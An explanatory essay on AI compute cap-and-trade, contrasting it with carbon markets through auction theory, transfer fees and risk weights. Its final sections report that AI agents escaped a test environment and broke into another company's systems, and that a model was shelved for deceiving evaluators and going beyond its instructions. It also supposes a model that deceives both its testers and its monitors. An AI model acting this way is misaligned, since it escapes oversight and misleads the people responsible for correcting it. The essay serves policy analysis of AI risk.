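# Why the buyer's identity matters in trading AI compute allowances but not carbon allowances

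## How carbon trading works without asking who the buyer is

Under cap and trade, a government limits pollution by fixing the total that a group of polluters may emit, issuing allowances that add up to that total, and letting the polluters trade them. The European Union has run such a system for greenhouse gases since 2005. In 2026 several writers proposed a similar market in the computing power that firms use to build and run artificial intelligence. Carbon markets work without anyone asking who a buyer is or what the buyer intends, because of a physical fact about carbon dioxide. A market in computing power could work that way only if something similar were true of computing.

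### Caps, allowances and surrender

In the European system, one allowance gives the right to emit one metric ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, according to the European Commission. The total number of allowances is capped, and the cap shrinks every year. Firms buy most allowances at auction, receive some free, and trade them among themselves. Each firm must then surrender, or hand in, enough allowances to cover everything it emitted. Firms enter their verified emissions for the past year by 31 March and surrender the matching allowances by 30 September, according to *Union Registry accounts* from Ireland's EPA. A firm that falls short pays 100 euros, adjusted for inflation, for each missing ton. The adjusted penalty for 2022 was about 121 euros per ton, according to *Understanding the European Emissions Trading System*, a guide from DEHSt, the German trading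 authority.

Carbon taxes and trading systems together now cover almost 30% of the world's emissions. The EU system covers power stations, heavy industry, airlines and shipping. Emissions from these sectors have fallen by more than half since 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. Trading produces such a fall only if the cap is below what firms would otherwise emit. In the first three years, regulators lacked reliable emissions data and issued more allowances than firms needed, and the price dropped to zero in 2007.

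### Why only the total matters

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so economists call it a uniformly mixed pollutant. On the standard view, described in The New Republic's *Is All CO2 Created Equal?*, greenhouse gases from a factory in China have the same effect on global temperatures, pound for pound, as those from cars in Delaware. The article reports a Stanford study that slightly qualifies this view, but carbon trading systems are based on it. Location matters for many other pollutants, such as sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain in particular places. Tietenberg (2010) points out in *Cap-and-Trade* that a single permit price no longer suffices in such cases, because sources that do more damage to the protected place have to pay more per unit.

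Suppose two emitters, A and B, release e_A and e_B tons. When emissions mix uniformly, the climate harm, D(e_A + e_B), depends only on their sum. If A emits 100 tons less and B emits 100 tons more, the sum and the harm stay the same. This is true whatever the shape of D, so a regulator can allow the trade without knowing how much damage a ton does.

Suppose A and B would each emit 1,000 tons without a limit, and a regulator gives each of them 900 allowances, so each must cut 100 tons. Cutting emissions costs A 20 a ton and B 60, because B has older equipment. A offers to sell B 100 allowances at 40 each.

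| | No trade | A sells B 100 allowances at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A's emissions | 900 | 800 |
| B's emissions | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total emissions | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| A's net cost | 2,000 | 0 (4,000 for cuts, less 4,000 from the sale) |
| B's net cost | 6,000 | 4,000 (for the allowances) |
| Combined cost | 8,000 | 4,000 |

Each firm gains 2,000, and total emissions stay at 1,800 tons. Any price between 20 and 60 would leave both better off; the price only affects how they split the saving. In real firms, each additional ton usually costs more to cut, and trading stops when cutting one more ton would cost both firms the same.

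The seller of a carbon allowance has no reason to ask anything about the buyer except what the buyer will pay. The regulator has no reason to ask who the buyer is either, because the worst the buyer can do with an allowance is emit a ton that the cap already counts. Under Article 19 of the European trading directive, "Any person may hold allowances." The American market in sulfur allowances was similarly open. Tietenberg notes that even private individuals could buy allowances to retire them, which reduced how much power companies could emit.

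### The independence property

The two emitters also show why it matters little who receives the allowances first. If the regulator gives all 1,800 to A, B will pay up to 60 each for the 1,000 it needs, so A sells them, cuts its own emissions by 200 tons and ends at 800. If B gets all 1,800 instead, it keeps the 1,000 it can use and sells the other 800 to A. In both cases, each emitter ends up emitting the same amount as after the trade in the table, though whoever received the allowances first is richer.

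Under certain conditions, allowances end up with the same users no matter who receives them first, and the market meets the cap at the lowest total cost. Hahn and Stavins (2010) call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. It holds because receiving free allowances does not change what it costs a firm to cut one more ton. A firm that got an allowance for free still gives up the market price when it uses the allowance instead of selling it.

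Before 1960, economists mostly wanted to tax pollution, while policymakers preferred legal limits on each source. In 1960, Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a victim who can bargain will reach the same efficient outcome whichever of them holds the legal right at the start. He assumed that bargaining costs nothing, the change in their wealth does not alter what they want, and the bargain does not affect third parties. Thomas Crocker, writing about air in 1966, and John Dales, writing about water in 1968, turned this idea into a practical scheme of transferable permits under a fixed total. David Montgomery gave a rigorous proof in 1972 for a harder case than carbon, a system that sets air quality targets at many separate points, and later researchers showed the same for plain emissions permits.

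Legislators like the property because it helps them pass laws. A law usually needs concessions to pass, and concessions usually make it weaker or more expensive. Under cap and trade, a government can fix the cap first, and the legislature can then win over whichever interests it needs by giving them allowances, without harming the environment. Hahn and Stavins give the example of the US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Power companies in Ohio burned high-sulfur coal and faced especially high costs, the Senate awarded them "bonus allowances", and the bill gained the support of Ohio's Senator John Glenn.

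In Europe, power producers' emissions mostly seem not to depend on how many free allowances they receive. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, tested this using a change in the rules on free allowances. For the sector as a whole and for the larger emitters, the data were consistent with independence, and firms that lost free allowances bought more on the market. Small emitters looked like a possible exception. Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, agreed about the sector and the large emitters, and in most of their checks did not find the exception for small ones. But when they used a different definition of which firms the rule change affected, most estimates reversed sign, so the result is less solid than the agreement suggests. Across other markets, Hahn and Stavins found support for independence in some cases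 and not in others. Trading costs and market power are among the things that can prevent it.

### What carbon registries check

Carbon registries, the databases that record who owns which allowances, do check their account holders. The checks became stricter after theft and fraud in the European market in 2010 and 2011. In early 2011 the European Commission suspended all national registries until each one met minimum security standards. The Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* lists the security measures that followed, including two-factor logins, delays on transfers and stronger know-your-customer checks, which require a registry to establish who a customer is and who controls it before serving it.

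The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019) lets national administrators refuse to open an account, but none of the grounds it spells out concern how much the applicant emits, or how, or why. An administrator may refuse if the applicant's papers are false or incomplete. It may also refuse if the applicant or one of its directors is under investigation, or has been convicted in the past five years, for allowance fraud, money laundering, terrorist financing or another serious crime for which the account could be used, or if it reasonably suspects that someone will use the account for such crimes. National law can add further grounds, and member states can set conditions of their own. Ireland, for example, requires trading firms to show that they are resident or registered there and to confirm that they have registered for value added tax.

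The same regulation makes allowances fully fungible, meaning any one can replace any other. The Commission compares them to kilograms of sugar. Ordinary users cannot see an allowance's serial number, and a buyer in good faith keeps an allowance even if it turns out to be stolen. These rules protect property and confidence in the market. A ton of emissions causes the same warming whether or not the emitter stole the allowance for it.

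### Compute and compute allowances

Compute is the computing power that firms use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips called GPUs (graphics processing units). It is commonly measured either in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which count the arithmetic done, or in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) argues that compute suits regulation because cloud providers already meter and bill it to the GPU-hour. But a GPU-hour is less uniform than a ton of emissions, since a new chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an old one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours along with the type of chip, and includes an appendix on how to add up GPU-hours from different chips.

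Firms use compute mainly for training and inference. In a training run, chips process a vast body of data and adjust billions or trillions of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. The final weights are the finished model, so anyone who copies them has it without paying for the training. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that the largest training runs take close to 10^27 FLOPs and that an average query to a large model takes about 8 × 10^14. OpenAI was handling some 2.5 billion queries a day, or roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOPs a year. On these rough figures, serving customers for a year takes about as much computation as one very large training run.

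Lawmakers have treated training compute as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls thresholds one of the best tools currently available for identifying potentially high-risk models. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, used a compute threshold to define the most advanced models. Such a threshold triggers scrutiny of a single model but doesn't limit the total compute that all firms may use.

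A compute allowance would supply that limit. It would be a transferable right to use a set amount of compute, say a million GPU-hours, during a given period, under a fixed total for all participants. The holder, a firm or state, would report its compute use at the end of the period and surrender allowances to match, as a power station does with carbon. The right would be separate from the machines, so a firm without allowances would have to stop any work the cap covered even if its data center was full of chips, and a firm that had allowances but no chips would have to rent some.

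Trading allowances is also different from trading compute itself, which firms do whenever they rent chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips. These futures help firms guard against price changes but don't limit how much computing anyone does.

No tradable compute cap appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026, but there are proposals, and Bornstein and Bedi's is worked out in some detail. A governing body would give "AI Allowances", measured in units of electrical power, to every company whose computing exceeds a set level. Company i would receive

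A_i = O_i × B × C_i,

where O_i is the amount of computing it does, B is a benchmark for how much power a FLOP should take, and C_i is an adjustment that the governing body can raise or lower for each company. With C_i at 1, a company twice as efficient as the benchmark would need only half its allowances to carry on as before, and could sell the rest or save them for later. The scheme would cover inference only, because Bornstein and Bedi think that a cap on training would damage research. Since each company's share grows with its own computing, the total looks looser than Europe's carbon cap.

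They also model how a company chooses its number of FLOPs, x. The company balances better performance (the model's error falls as 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant) against a running cost of a per FLOP. With no allowances, it chooses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the allowance for one FLOP trades at a price b, it chooses x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller. The number of allowances the company received does not appear in this expression and affects only how many it buys or sells, so the independence property of carbon trading also holds for compute in this model.

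The carbon model carries over easily to AI compute because Bornstein and Bedi want the market to make AI more efficient, cut emissions from data centers and help academics and small companies compete. For emissions, at least, the buyer's identity matters little, because a megawatt serving one firm's customers does about the same damage as one serving another's if both come from the same grid. Their framework simply lets companies buy and sell allowances.

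Catastrophic risk is a different target. Christoph's proposal addresses it more closely, with tradable permits for high-stakes training runs and a requirement that rises or falls with the developer's assessed risk. But he warns against pushing the comparison with carbon too far: "Compute is not harm." Once a ton of carbon dioxide is in the air, it does the same damage whoever released it. Any serious damage from a training run comes later, from what someone does with the resulting model or fails to prevent. Coase's argument assumed that a bargain leaves third parties unaffected, and the sale of 100 tons from A to B meets that condition because total emissions stay the same. If A sells B 100 compute allowances, total compute also stays the same, but the danger to everyone else may change.

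## When the harm from a sale depends on the buyer

In the carbon example, total harm was D(e_A + e_B), which depends on one number, the sum of emissions. Suppose instead that A and B are AI developers using x_A and x_B units of compute. If each unit causes expected harm h_A when A uses it and h_B when B uses it, the total is

H = h_A x_A + h_B x_B.

Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars counts as 1,000 dollars. The rates h_A and h_B stand for everything about a holder that makes its computing more or less dangerous: how carefully it works, how well it guards its models and what it wants them for. If A sells q units to B, total compute stays the same, but expected harm changes by

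(h_B − h_A) × q.

A sale in a carbon market never changes total harm. The same is true for compute if both developers have the same rate h, because harm is then h(x_A + x_B), which depends only on the sum. It is also true if the risk depends only on total compute, as it might for a danger from the overall pace of AI progress if each developer's discoveries quickly reached the others. In general, a regulator can ignore who buys if one more unit would do the same harm in anyone's hands, however the units are divided.

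The real risk is probably a mixture, something like

H = D(x_A + x_B) + r_A x_A + r_B x_B,

where D is the harm that depends on the total and r_A and r_B are the extra rates that depend on the holder. An ordinary cap limits the first part, while trading can raise or lower the rest.

Constant rates are a simplification, because a holder's harm per unit may rise with the amount it uses. Ten units may be too few to train anything dangerous, and ten thousand may be plenty. The effect of a small sale on total harm therefore depends on the harm from the last unit each party uses.

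Regulators faced a similar problem with sulfur dioxide, but they knew where each power station was, and buying an allowance didn't change its location. A developer's harm rate is much harder to observe, and it can change.

### A profitable trade that does net harm

Suppose A holds 100 allowances and B holds none. A unit of compute is worth 5 to A and 8 to B. It causes expected harm of 1 if A uses it and 6 if B does. (These numbers are invented, and all are in the same currency.) If A sells everything to B at 6.50, each of them gains 150. Expected harm rises from 100 to 600, so everyone else loses 500. The sale leaves society 200 worse off, even though the cap is unchanged.

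After subtracting the harm, a unit is worth 4 if A holds it and 2 if B does. Trading moves allowances to whoever values compute most, even when they would do more good with someone else once harm is counted. A sale from A to B does net good only if B's extra value exceeds B's extra harm.

Free trade in compute need not make things worse. If a unit were worth 11 to B, the sale would be worthwhile despite the added danger. If the two harm rates were swapped, making A the more dangerous holder, the original sale would gain the parties 300 and cut expected harm by 500. The outcome depends on whether the highest bidders also tend to be the most dangerous. One reason they might be is that precautions cost money, so a developer that skips them may earn more from each unit and be able to bid more.

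The independence property is reassuring in a carbon market, but when harm depends on the user, it means a regulator cannot keep allowances with the safer user by choosing who receives them first. A regulator who knows that A is safer might give all the allowances to A, but A would then sell them to B. If B received them first, B would keep them.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1995), in *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, studied a single good whose use causes identity-dependent externalities, meaning harms or benefits to others that vary with who acquires it. Everyone in their model is fully informed, but nobody can make binding promises about the future. They proved that resale then leads to equally good or bad outcomes whoever owned the good first, and that these outcomes need not be the best for society. They concluded that independence from the initial owner and efficiency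 are "logically unrelated." In Coase's argument, by contrast, the starting point does not matter because bargaining always reaches the best outcome.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) later suggested, in their survey *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, that a good initial allocation with restrictions on resale may be better than free resale. For compute, that would mean giving allowances to careful developers and limiting whom they can sell to.

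Under at least one recent proposal, governments would sell permits to the highest bidder, and owners could trade them freely. The proposal is a scenario called "Plan A", by Larsen and colleagues, quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Countries cap their total production of robots and compute, and the state pays out the permit revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend." In the example above, B would win the auction. The dividend would compensate the public for some of the added danger but wouldn't reduce it. However, Plan A confines AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, so it could control dangerous holders in other ways, such as by monitoring them closely inside the zones.

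### Ukraine's missiles and the auction model

The best-known model of such sales was based on nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a large arsenal, including 176 intercontinental missiles. By one estimate, keeping a working arsenal would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year. Several countries wanted to buy weapons or nuclear material. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but they badly wanted to keep them from anyone else. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million toward dismantling them and $200 million more from President Clinton, and Russia apparently cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debt.

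In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) asked how a seller in this position could earn the most. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object. Buyer i's valuation, π_i, is what i would gain from owning it. If i gets the object, every other buyer j loses α_ij. These losses form a matrix, with a row for each possible buyer and a column for each party that might suffer. If nobody buys, everyone gets zero.

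Here is such a matrix with invented numbers, in which a third country wants the missiles:

| If the buyer is | Buyer's own gain | Loss to the US | Loss to Russia | Loss to the third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third country | 10 | 20 | 15 | – |
| The US | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The highest price the seller can get for the missiles is 10, from the third country. But it can collect more by threatening to sell to the third country unless the United States and Russia pay. The United States would pay up to 20 to prevent the sale and Russia up to 15, so the seller can collect almost 35 and keep the missiles. Neither country can protect itself by refusing to deal with the seller, because it would still be harmed if the third country got the missiles.

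In general, let W_i be the most that buyer i could lose from a sale to anyone else. If everyone knows all the valuations and losses, the seller's highest possible revenue is, up to a negligible amount,

(the sum of all W_i) + max{0, the largest value of π_i − Σ_j α_ij}.

The second part is the largest net gain any sale could produce, after subtracting the losses of all the other buyers. If every sale would do more harm than good, this part is zero. The seller then does best by not selling, and it still collects payments from everyone who fears a sale. Otherwise, it sells to the buyer whose purchase produces the largest net gain. Either way, the outcome is efficient for the seller and buyers taken together.

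A, the owner of compute allowances, could use the same threat by asking B's rivals to pay it not to sell to B. That would stop a harmful sale, but it would also reward A for threatening to make one. It would work only if A could credibly commit to carrying out the threat. It would also stop too few sales if most of the harm fell on people outside the market, since A can collect only from those who bargain with it.

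Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Auctions*, studied the sale of advertising, which is closer to compute in that the harm falls on people who are not bidding. In an ordinary auction the highest bidder wins regardless of the harm to others, so there is no limit to how bad the result can be. Parker and colleagues reject the option of letting the victims bid too, because it would disadvantage people with little money and because anyone might be affected by an endless number of other people's deals. The public at risk from an AI developer is in much the same position.

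### Why rivals may not block a dangerous buyer

Other developers or governments that fear B might still buy the allowances to keep B from getting them, but each would prefer that one of the others pay.

In an example from Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey (with illustrative numbers in place of its letters), two established firms have no use for a license, but each would lose 10 if a newcomer got it. The license is worth 8 to the newcomer. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, one of the established firms could win and pay 8, which protects both of them. The firm that pays would have been better off staying out and letting the other outbid the newcomer. As a result, there is no equilibrium in which all three firms are certain to take part. Even if all three do take part, the established firms may each bid high only some of the time, so the newcomer sometimes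 wins, gaining 8 while the other two lose 20 in total.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, found that a firm may also stay out of the bidding because its presence would frighten a rival into bidding high and winning. If the firm expects to lose anyway, it may do better to withdraw, since the good may then go to a third firm that it fears less than that rival. Jehiel and Moldovanu use this to explain a fight over the French mineral water company Perrier. The food company BSN was competing for it with Italy's Agnelli group, the owners of Fiat. BSN expected to lose, so it sold its Perrier shares to Nestlé, a powerful competitor that it feared less than the Agnellis, and Nestlé took control.

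Rivals that buy something to block another buyer may have no use for it themselves. The same article suggests that some patents go unused because a competitor bought a modest invention only to keep it from the firm that would benefit most. Compute allowances bought to block a rival would also sit idle, which would tighten the cap, much as retiring allowances did in the sulfur market.

Letting the firms negotiate and pay each other would not be enough either. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that an agreement can be stable only if some buyer's own gain is at least twice the total harm its purchase would do to the other buyers. Otherwise some group can always do better by breaking the agreement. B would fail this test even if all the harm it caused fell on other would-be buyers, since its gain of 8 is less than twice the harm of 6.

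These fears also affect prices, because the amount a firm will pay for an allowance depends on who would otherwise get it. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, studied auctions in which each buyer privately knows how much it would lose if any particular rival won. When the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each buyer bids its own gain plus the loss it expects if someone else wins. A developer that would earn 5 from a unit of compute and expects to lose 3 if a competitor gets it will bid 8. A regulator who saw only the bids could not distinguish this developer from one that would earn 8 and expects no loss if a competitor wins.

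### What an auction cannot find out

So far the seller has known how much harm each buyer would do. In the second half of the missile article, Jehiel and colleagues assume instead that only the buyer knows its own valuation and the harm it would cause each of the others. The seller can ask about both, but it cannot use the answer about harm. The harm falls on others, so it does not change what the buyer is willing to pay. If reporting less harm improved the chance of winning, every buyer would report a low number. The seller therefore has to treat all buyers with the same valuation alike and allow only for the average harm.

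Their worked example has two buyers. Each buyer's valuation of the object is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The harm a buyer would do to the other by getting the object is independent of its valuation and is also equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. To earn the most, the seller should offer the object to the buyer with the higher valuation, and only if that valuation is at least 0.75. Without the harm, the threshold would be 0.5. Even a buyer with no chance of winning has to pay 0.375, and it is willing to pay because the seller would otherwise give the object to the other buyer.

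This leads to some harmful sales and prevents some worthwhile ones. Suppose the higher valuation is 0.8 and that buyer would do harm of 1. The sale goes ahead, although it does more harm than good. If the higher valuation is 0.7 and that buyer would do harm of only 0.1, there is no sale, although it would have been well worth making. The second mistake happens partly because this seller holds out for a high price to raise revenue, which a public regulator might not do. A regulator could still make the first mistake, because its auction couldn't distinguish a careful buyer from a dangerous one either.

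Whether an auction can guarantee the best outcome depends on who knows about the harm. If each potential victim knows its own losses and takes part, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism solves the problem. It charges each participant the amount by which its presence makes the others worse off, and the 2005 survey confirms that this still leads to the best outcome when people care who wins. But if one party knows the relevant facts and another bears the losses, and those facts have several dimensions, then in general no auction can guarantee the best outcome. A developer usually knows more about its own precautions and plans than the people it puts at risk do, so a regulator needs information about buyers from somewhere other than their bids.

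### Charging for the added harm

If a regulator has that information, it can charge A and B for the extra harm. B's rate is 6 and A's is 1, so the fee for moving a unit from A to B is 5. The parties would gain only 3 a unit from the sale, so they do not make it. If a unit were worth 12 to B, they would gain 7 and have 2 left after the fee, which is what society would gain. The regulator does not need to know what compute is worth to either of them. The total fee would be the same if they traded through an intermediary. If A sold to C, whose rate is 3, and C sold to B, the two fees would be 2 and 3.

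The fee alone does not help if B receives the allowances first. A unit does more good with A, but A will pay only 5 and B wants at least 8. The regulator would also have to pay a refund of 5 when a unit moves from B to A. A could then offer up to 10, and B would sell. With both the fee and the refund, A ends up with the allowances whoever receives them first, so the independence property holds again, now with the right result. Charging each holder for its compute use at its own harm rate would have the same effect without refunds, because a unit would be worth 4 to A after the charge and only 2 to B.

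Parker and colleagues prove a version of this for auctions. The auctioneer inspects the winners afterwards and charges them a penalty that depends on the harm they did. If the penalty equals the harm, each bidder does best to bid its own value minus the harm it would do, and the bidder that adds most to total welfare wins. Instead of inspecting every winner, the auctioneer can inspect one in ten at random and charge ten times the penalty.

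They also study a cruder penalty that any bidder may have to pay, which drives the most harmful bidders away. They show that it can be right to drive away even a bidder that would do more good than harm. Suppose two bidders compete for one unit of compute, and each is equally likely to be a developer like A or one like B. If both can bid, a B-type wins whenever there is one, and the average net benefit is 2.5. If the penalty keeps B-types away, the average rises to 3, even though nobody gets the unit a quarter of the time. The average rises because a B-type, despite doing some net good with the unit, too often takes it from an A-type that would have done more.

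Penalties after the fact work better for advertising than for catastrophes. A company that caused a disaster could not pay for the damage, and no penalty would undo it. A fee on compute would therefore have to be charged before any harm occurred, based on an estimate of that harm.

### Risk weights

A regulator could instead change what an allowance buys. A risk weight is a multiplier that makes a riskier holder surrender more allowances for the same compute. If A's weight is w_A, B's is w_B and there are R allowances, the limit becomes

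w_A x_A + w_B x_B ≤ R.

If the weights equal the harm rates, the left side is the total expected harm, so the number of allowances caps that harm however the holders trade.

With weights of 1 and 6, A needs one allowance for each unit of compute and B needs six, so A's 100 allowances would give B about 16.7 units. An allowance is worth 5 to A but only about 1.33 (8/6) to B, so A has no reason to sell. The table shows the outcome in each case.

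| | A keeps the allowances | B buys them, no weights | B buys them, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 100 | 100 | 16.7 |
| Value to the user | 500 | 800 | 133 |
| Expected harm | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| Value minus harm | 400 | 200 | 33 |

Both the transfer fee and the weights stop the harmful sale, but their effects differ if a unit is worth more than 10 to B. With the fee, B then buys, and expected harm rises to 600. With the weights, B buys only if a unit is worth more than 30 to it, and expected harm stays at 100. The fee fixes the price of added risk but not the amount, and the weights do the reverse. Fees therefore make more sense if society would accept more risk for enough benefit, and weights if the risk must stay below some level whatever the benefit.

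A cap that fixes total risk lets total compute vary. Suppose B starts with 600 allowances and uses 100 units of compute. If B sells all its allowances to A, A can use 600 units. Expected harm is 600 before and after the sale, but total compute has grown sixfold. This would be a serious problem if the cap were also supposed to slow AI development or limit its use of electricity, since those effects depend on total compute. A regulator that wanted to limit both risk and total compute would need a second cap, on unweighted compute.

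Weights also reward developers for becoming safer. If B held 100 allowances and halved its harm rate to 3, and the regulator lowered its weight to match, B could use 33.3 units instead of 16.7. The extra compute would be worth about 133 to B, so B would spend up to that much on precautions. But expected harm would still be 100, because B would do twice as much computing at half the harm rate. Total expected harm falls only if the regulator issues fewer allowances.

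### Risk-weighted permits and the comparison with banks

Christoph's tradable permits for high-stakes training runs would work similarly. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, based on compute thresholds and signs of what the models can do, and cap the compute available for those runs in each period. Developers would need permits measured in units of compute. Independent evaluations would inform a multiplier for each developer, so that developers with better safeguards and less risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run. The regulator would enforce the system with random audits, rather than by monitoring every run in real time, and with penalties that grow with repeated violations.

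Once developers have different multipliers, the cap that Christoph describes as a limit on compute instead limits compute weighted by risk. The total amount of compute allowed then depends on which developers end up with the permits. Christoph does not give a formula for the multiplier or say how evaluators should determine it. He acknowledges that regulators would struggle to define high-stakes runs and to stop developers from splitting work into smaller runs to avoid the rules.

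Christoph points to banking to show that weights can work despite such problems. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their own capital, and to use more of it for riskier loans. These rules have the same difficulties with measurement, gaming and enforcement, but he argues that an imperfect price on risk is better than none.

Bank capital rules are a helpful but limited comparison. Their risk weights apply mainly to a bank's loans, and regulators can estimate the weights from a long record of loans that went bad. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Capital rules also don't cap the total risk that banks take, because a bank that wants to lend more can raise more capital. With a fixed number of compute permits, one developer can expand only if another gives up permits or someone's multiplier falls.

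Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, also borrows from bank regulation and gives a formula. It multiplies the compute used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. The result is a rough measure of how much damage the model could do if it went wrong. Mehta compares it to banks' risk-weighted assets, which are also estimates, and would publish it with confidence intervals. A completely isolated model would otherwise score zero, so he sets a minimum for the reach of any highly capable model. A high score would lead to more testing, stricter isolation or slower deployment, but Mehta does not propose tradable permits.

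His formula would need changes before it could serve as a weight under a fixed cap. One factor compares a model's autonomy with that of the most autonomous model in the industry, and the other compares how widely it is used with the most widely used model. If the leading model became twice as autonomous, every other model's score would halve even though none had become safer. Holders could then do more computing with the same allowances, and total risk would rise. The formula also accounts for the model and how its developer uses it, but not for whether the developer can protect the model from theft or what the developer plans to do with it.

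### What the weights need

Weights can keep total risk under the cap only if someone can measure each holder's harm rate, the rate stays with the holder, and the participants agree on it.

Accurate measurement matters more when allowances can be traded. Suppose B's true rate is 6 but the regulator gives it a weight of 1.5. An allowance is then worth 5.33 to B and only 5 to A, so A sells. B's 100 allowances give it 66.7 units of compute and cause expected harm of 400, four times what the cap was supposed to allow. If the regulator had set the weight at 3, still only half the true rate, B would not have bought. The regulator cannot count on its mistakes to cancel out, because holders whose weights are too low have a reason to buy, and those whose weights are too high have a reason to sell.

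Regulators seem likely to make large mistakes when estimating harm from AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains why various AI harms are hard to price. It is difficult to forecast which capabilities people will misuse and who will misuse them, and the paper calls estimates of the probability and expected harm of catastrophic risks "inherently speculative." Parker and colleagues had an easier task with political advertising on X, where they could estimate harm from a large number of posts and the notes that users added to them. Even so, they put the possible gains from their penalties at anywhere from $1 million to $10 million a month and warn that this is only illustrative. A regulator of compute would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a developer's safety practices, and might do better to sort holders into a few broad groups than to try to set an exact rate for each one.

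The second condition fails if someone else ends up using the compute or the model. Suppose B pays A to run its computing. A surrenders one allowance per unit, B gets the results of 100 units, and expected harm is 600 although the accounts show 100. The weight therefore has to depend on who controls the work, even if another company owns the allowances and the chips. Theft is harder to deal with, since someone who copies a finished model needs no allowances for its training. A holder may also get new owners, cut its safety staff or come under government orders after buying allowances on favorable terms. Jehiel and colleagues point out that the harm usually comes from what the buyer does after the sale, and they assume in their model that no contract can control it. In a compute market, regular reviews and the power to raise a holder's weight later could help, though not with a model that someone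 has already copied.

Agreeing on weights is difficult because the harm from a sale depends on who suffers it as well as who buys. In the missile matrix, a sale to the third country does 20 units of harm to the United States and 15 to Russia. To combine such numbers into a single weight for each holder, someone has to decide how much each party's losses count. A regulator can impose that decision on firms within one country, but nobody can impose it on different countries. Two governments might each give their own developers a weight of 1 and the other side's a weight of 6, and each would then consider it harmful to sell allowances to the other. They could compromise by giving all developers the same weight, but that would bring back the unweighted market, in which B buys A's allowances.

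## The holder's safety practices

A developer's harm rate depends partly on how carefully it works, which it can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that building AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends partly on the developer's willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has a commercial interest in the view that a careful company can build AI safely. But his narrower point, that the same technology carries different risks depending on who develops it, is easy to check by following a block of compute from its purchase to possible harm.

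### From a block of compute to possible harm

A developer that buys enough allowances for one large training run decides, during training, how often to test the model and how well to seal off the computers on which the tests run. Harm can start then, before any customer has used the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it was securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It also promised more research on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend).

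After training, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards such as filters on certain requests, and decides whether to release it. After release, the developer can watch for misuse and cut off users or withdraw the model.

A simple formula shows how these choices combine. Let p be the chance that a training run produces a model with a dangerous flaw, d the chance that tests find the flaw, a the chance that the developer then holds the model back, and m the chance that monitoring fails to prevent harm after release. The chance of harm from a released model is

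p × (1 − d × a) × m.

In an invented example, two developers each have a p of 10% and tests that find 90% of flaws. The first always holds back a model that fails its tests, so a flawed model gets out in 1% of its runs. The second does so only half the time, so a flawed model gets out in 5.5% of its runs. If monitoring fails 20% of the time at the first developer and 50% at the second, the chances of harm are 0.2% and 2.75% per run, almost 14 times as high for the second. This calculation treats the failures as independent, but real ones are not, since a model that deceives its testers may also deceive the people monitoring it. A regulator that compared only the developers' tests would see no difference between them.

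OpenAI had to make such a decision in September 2026. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described the decision as a delay.

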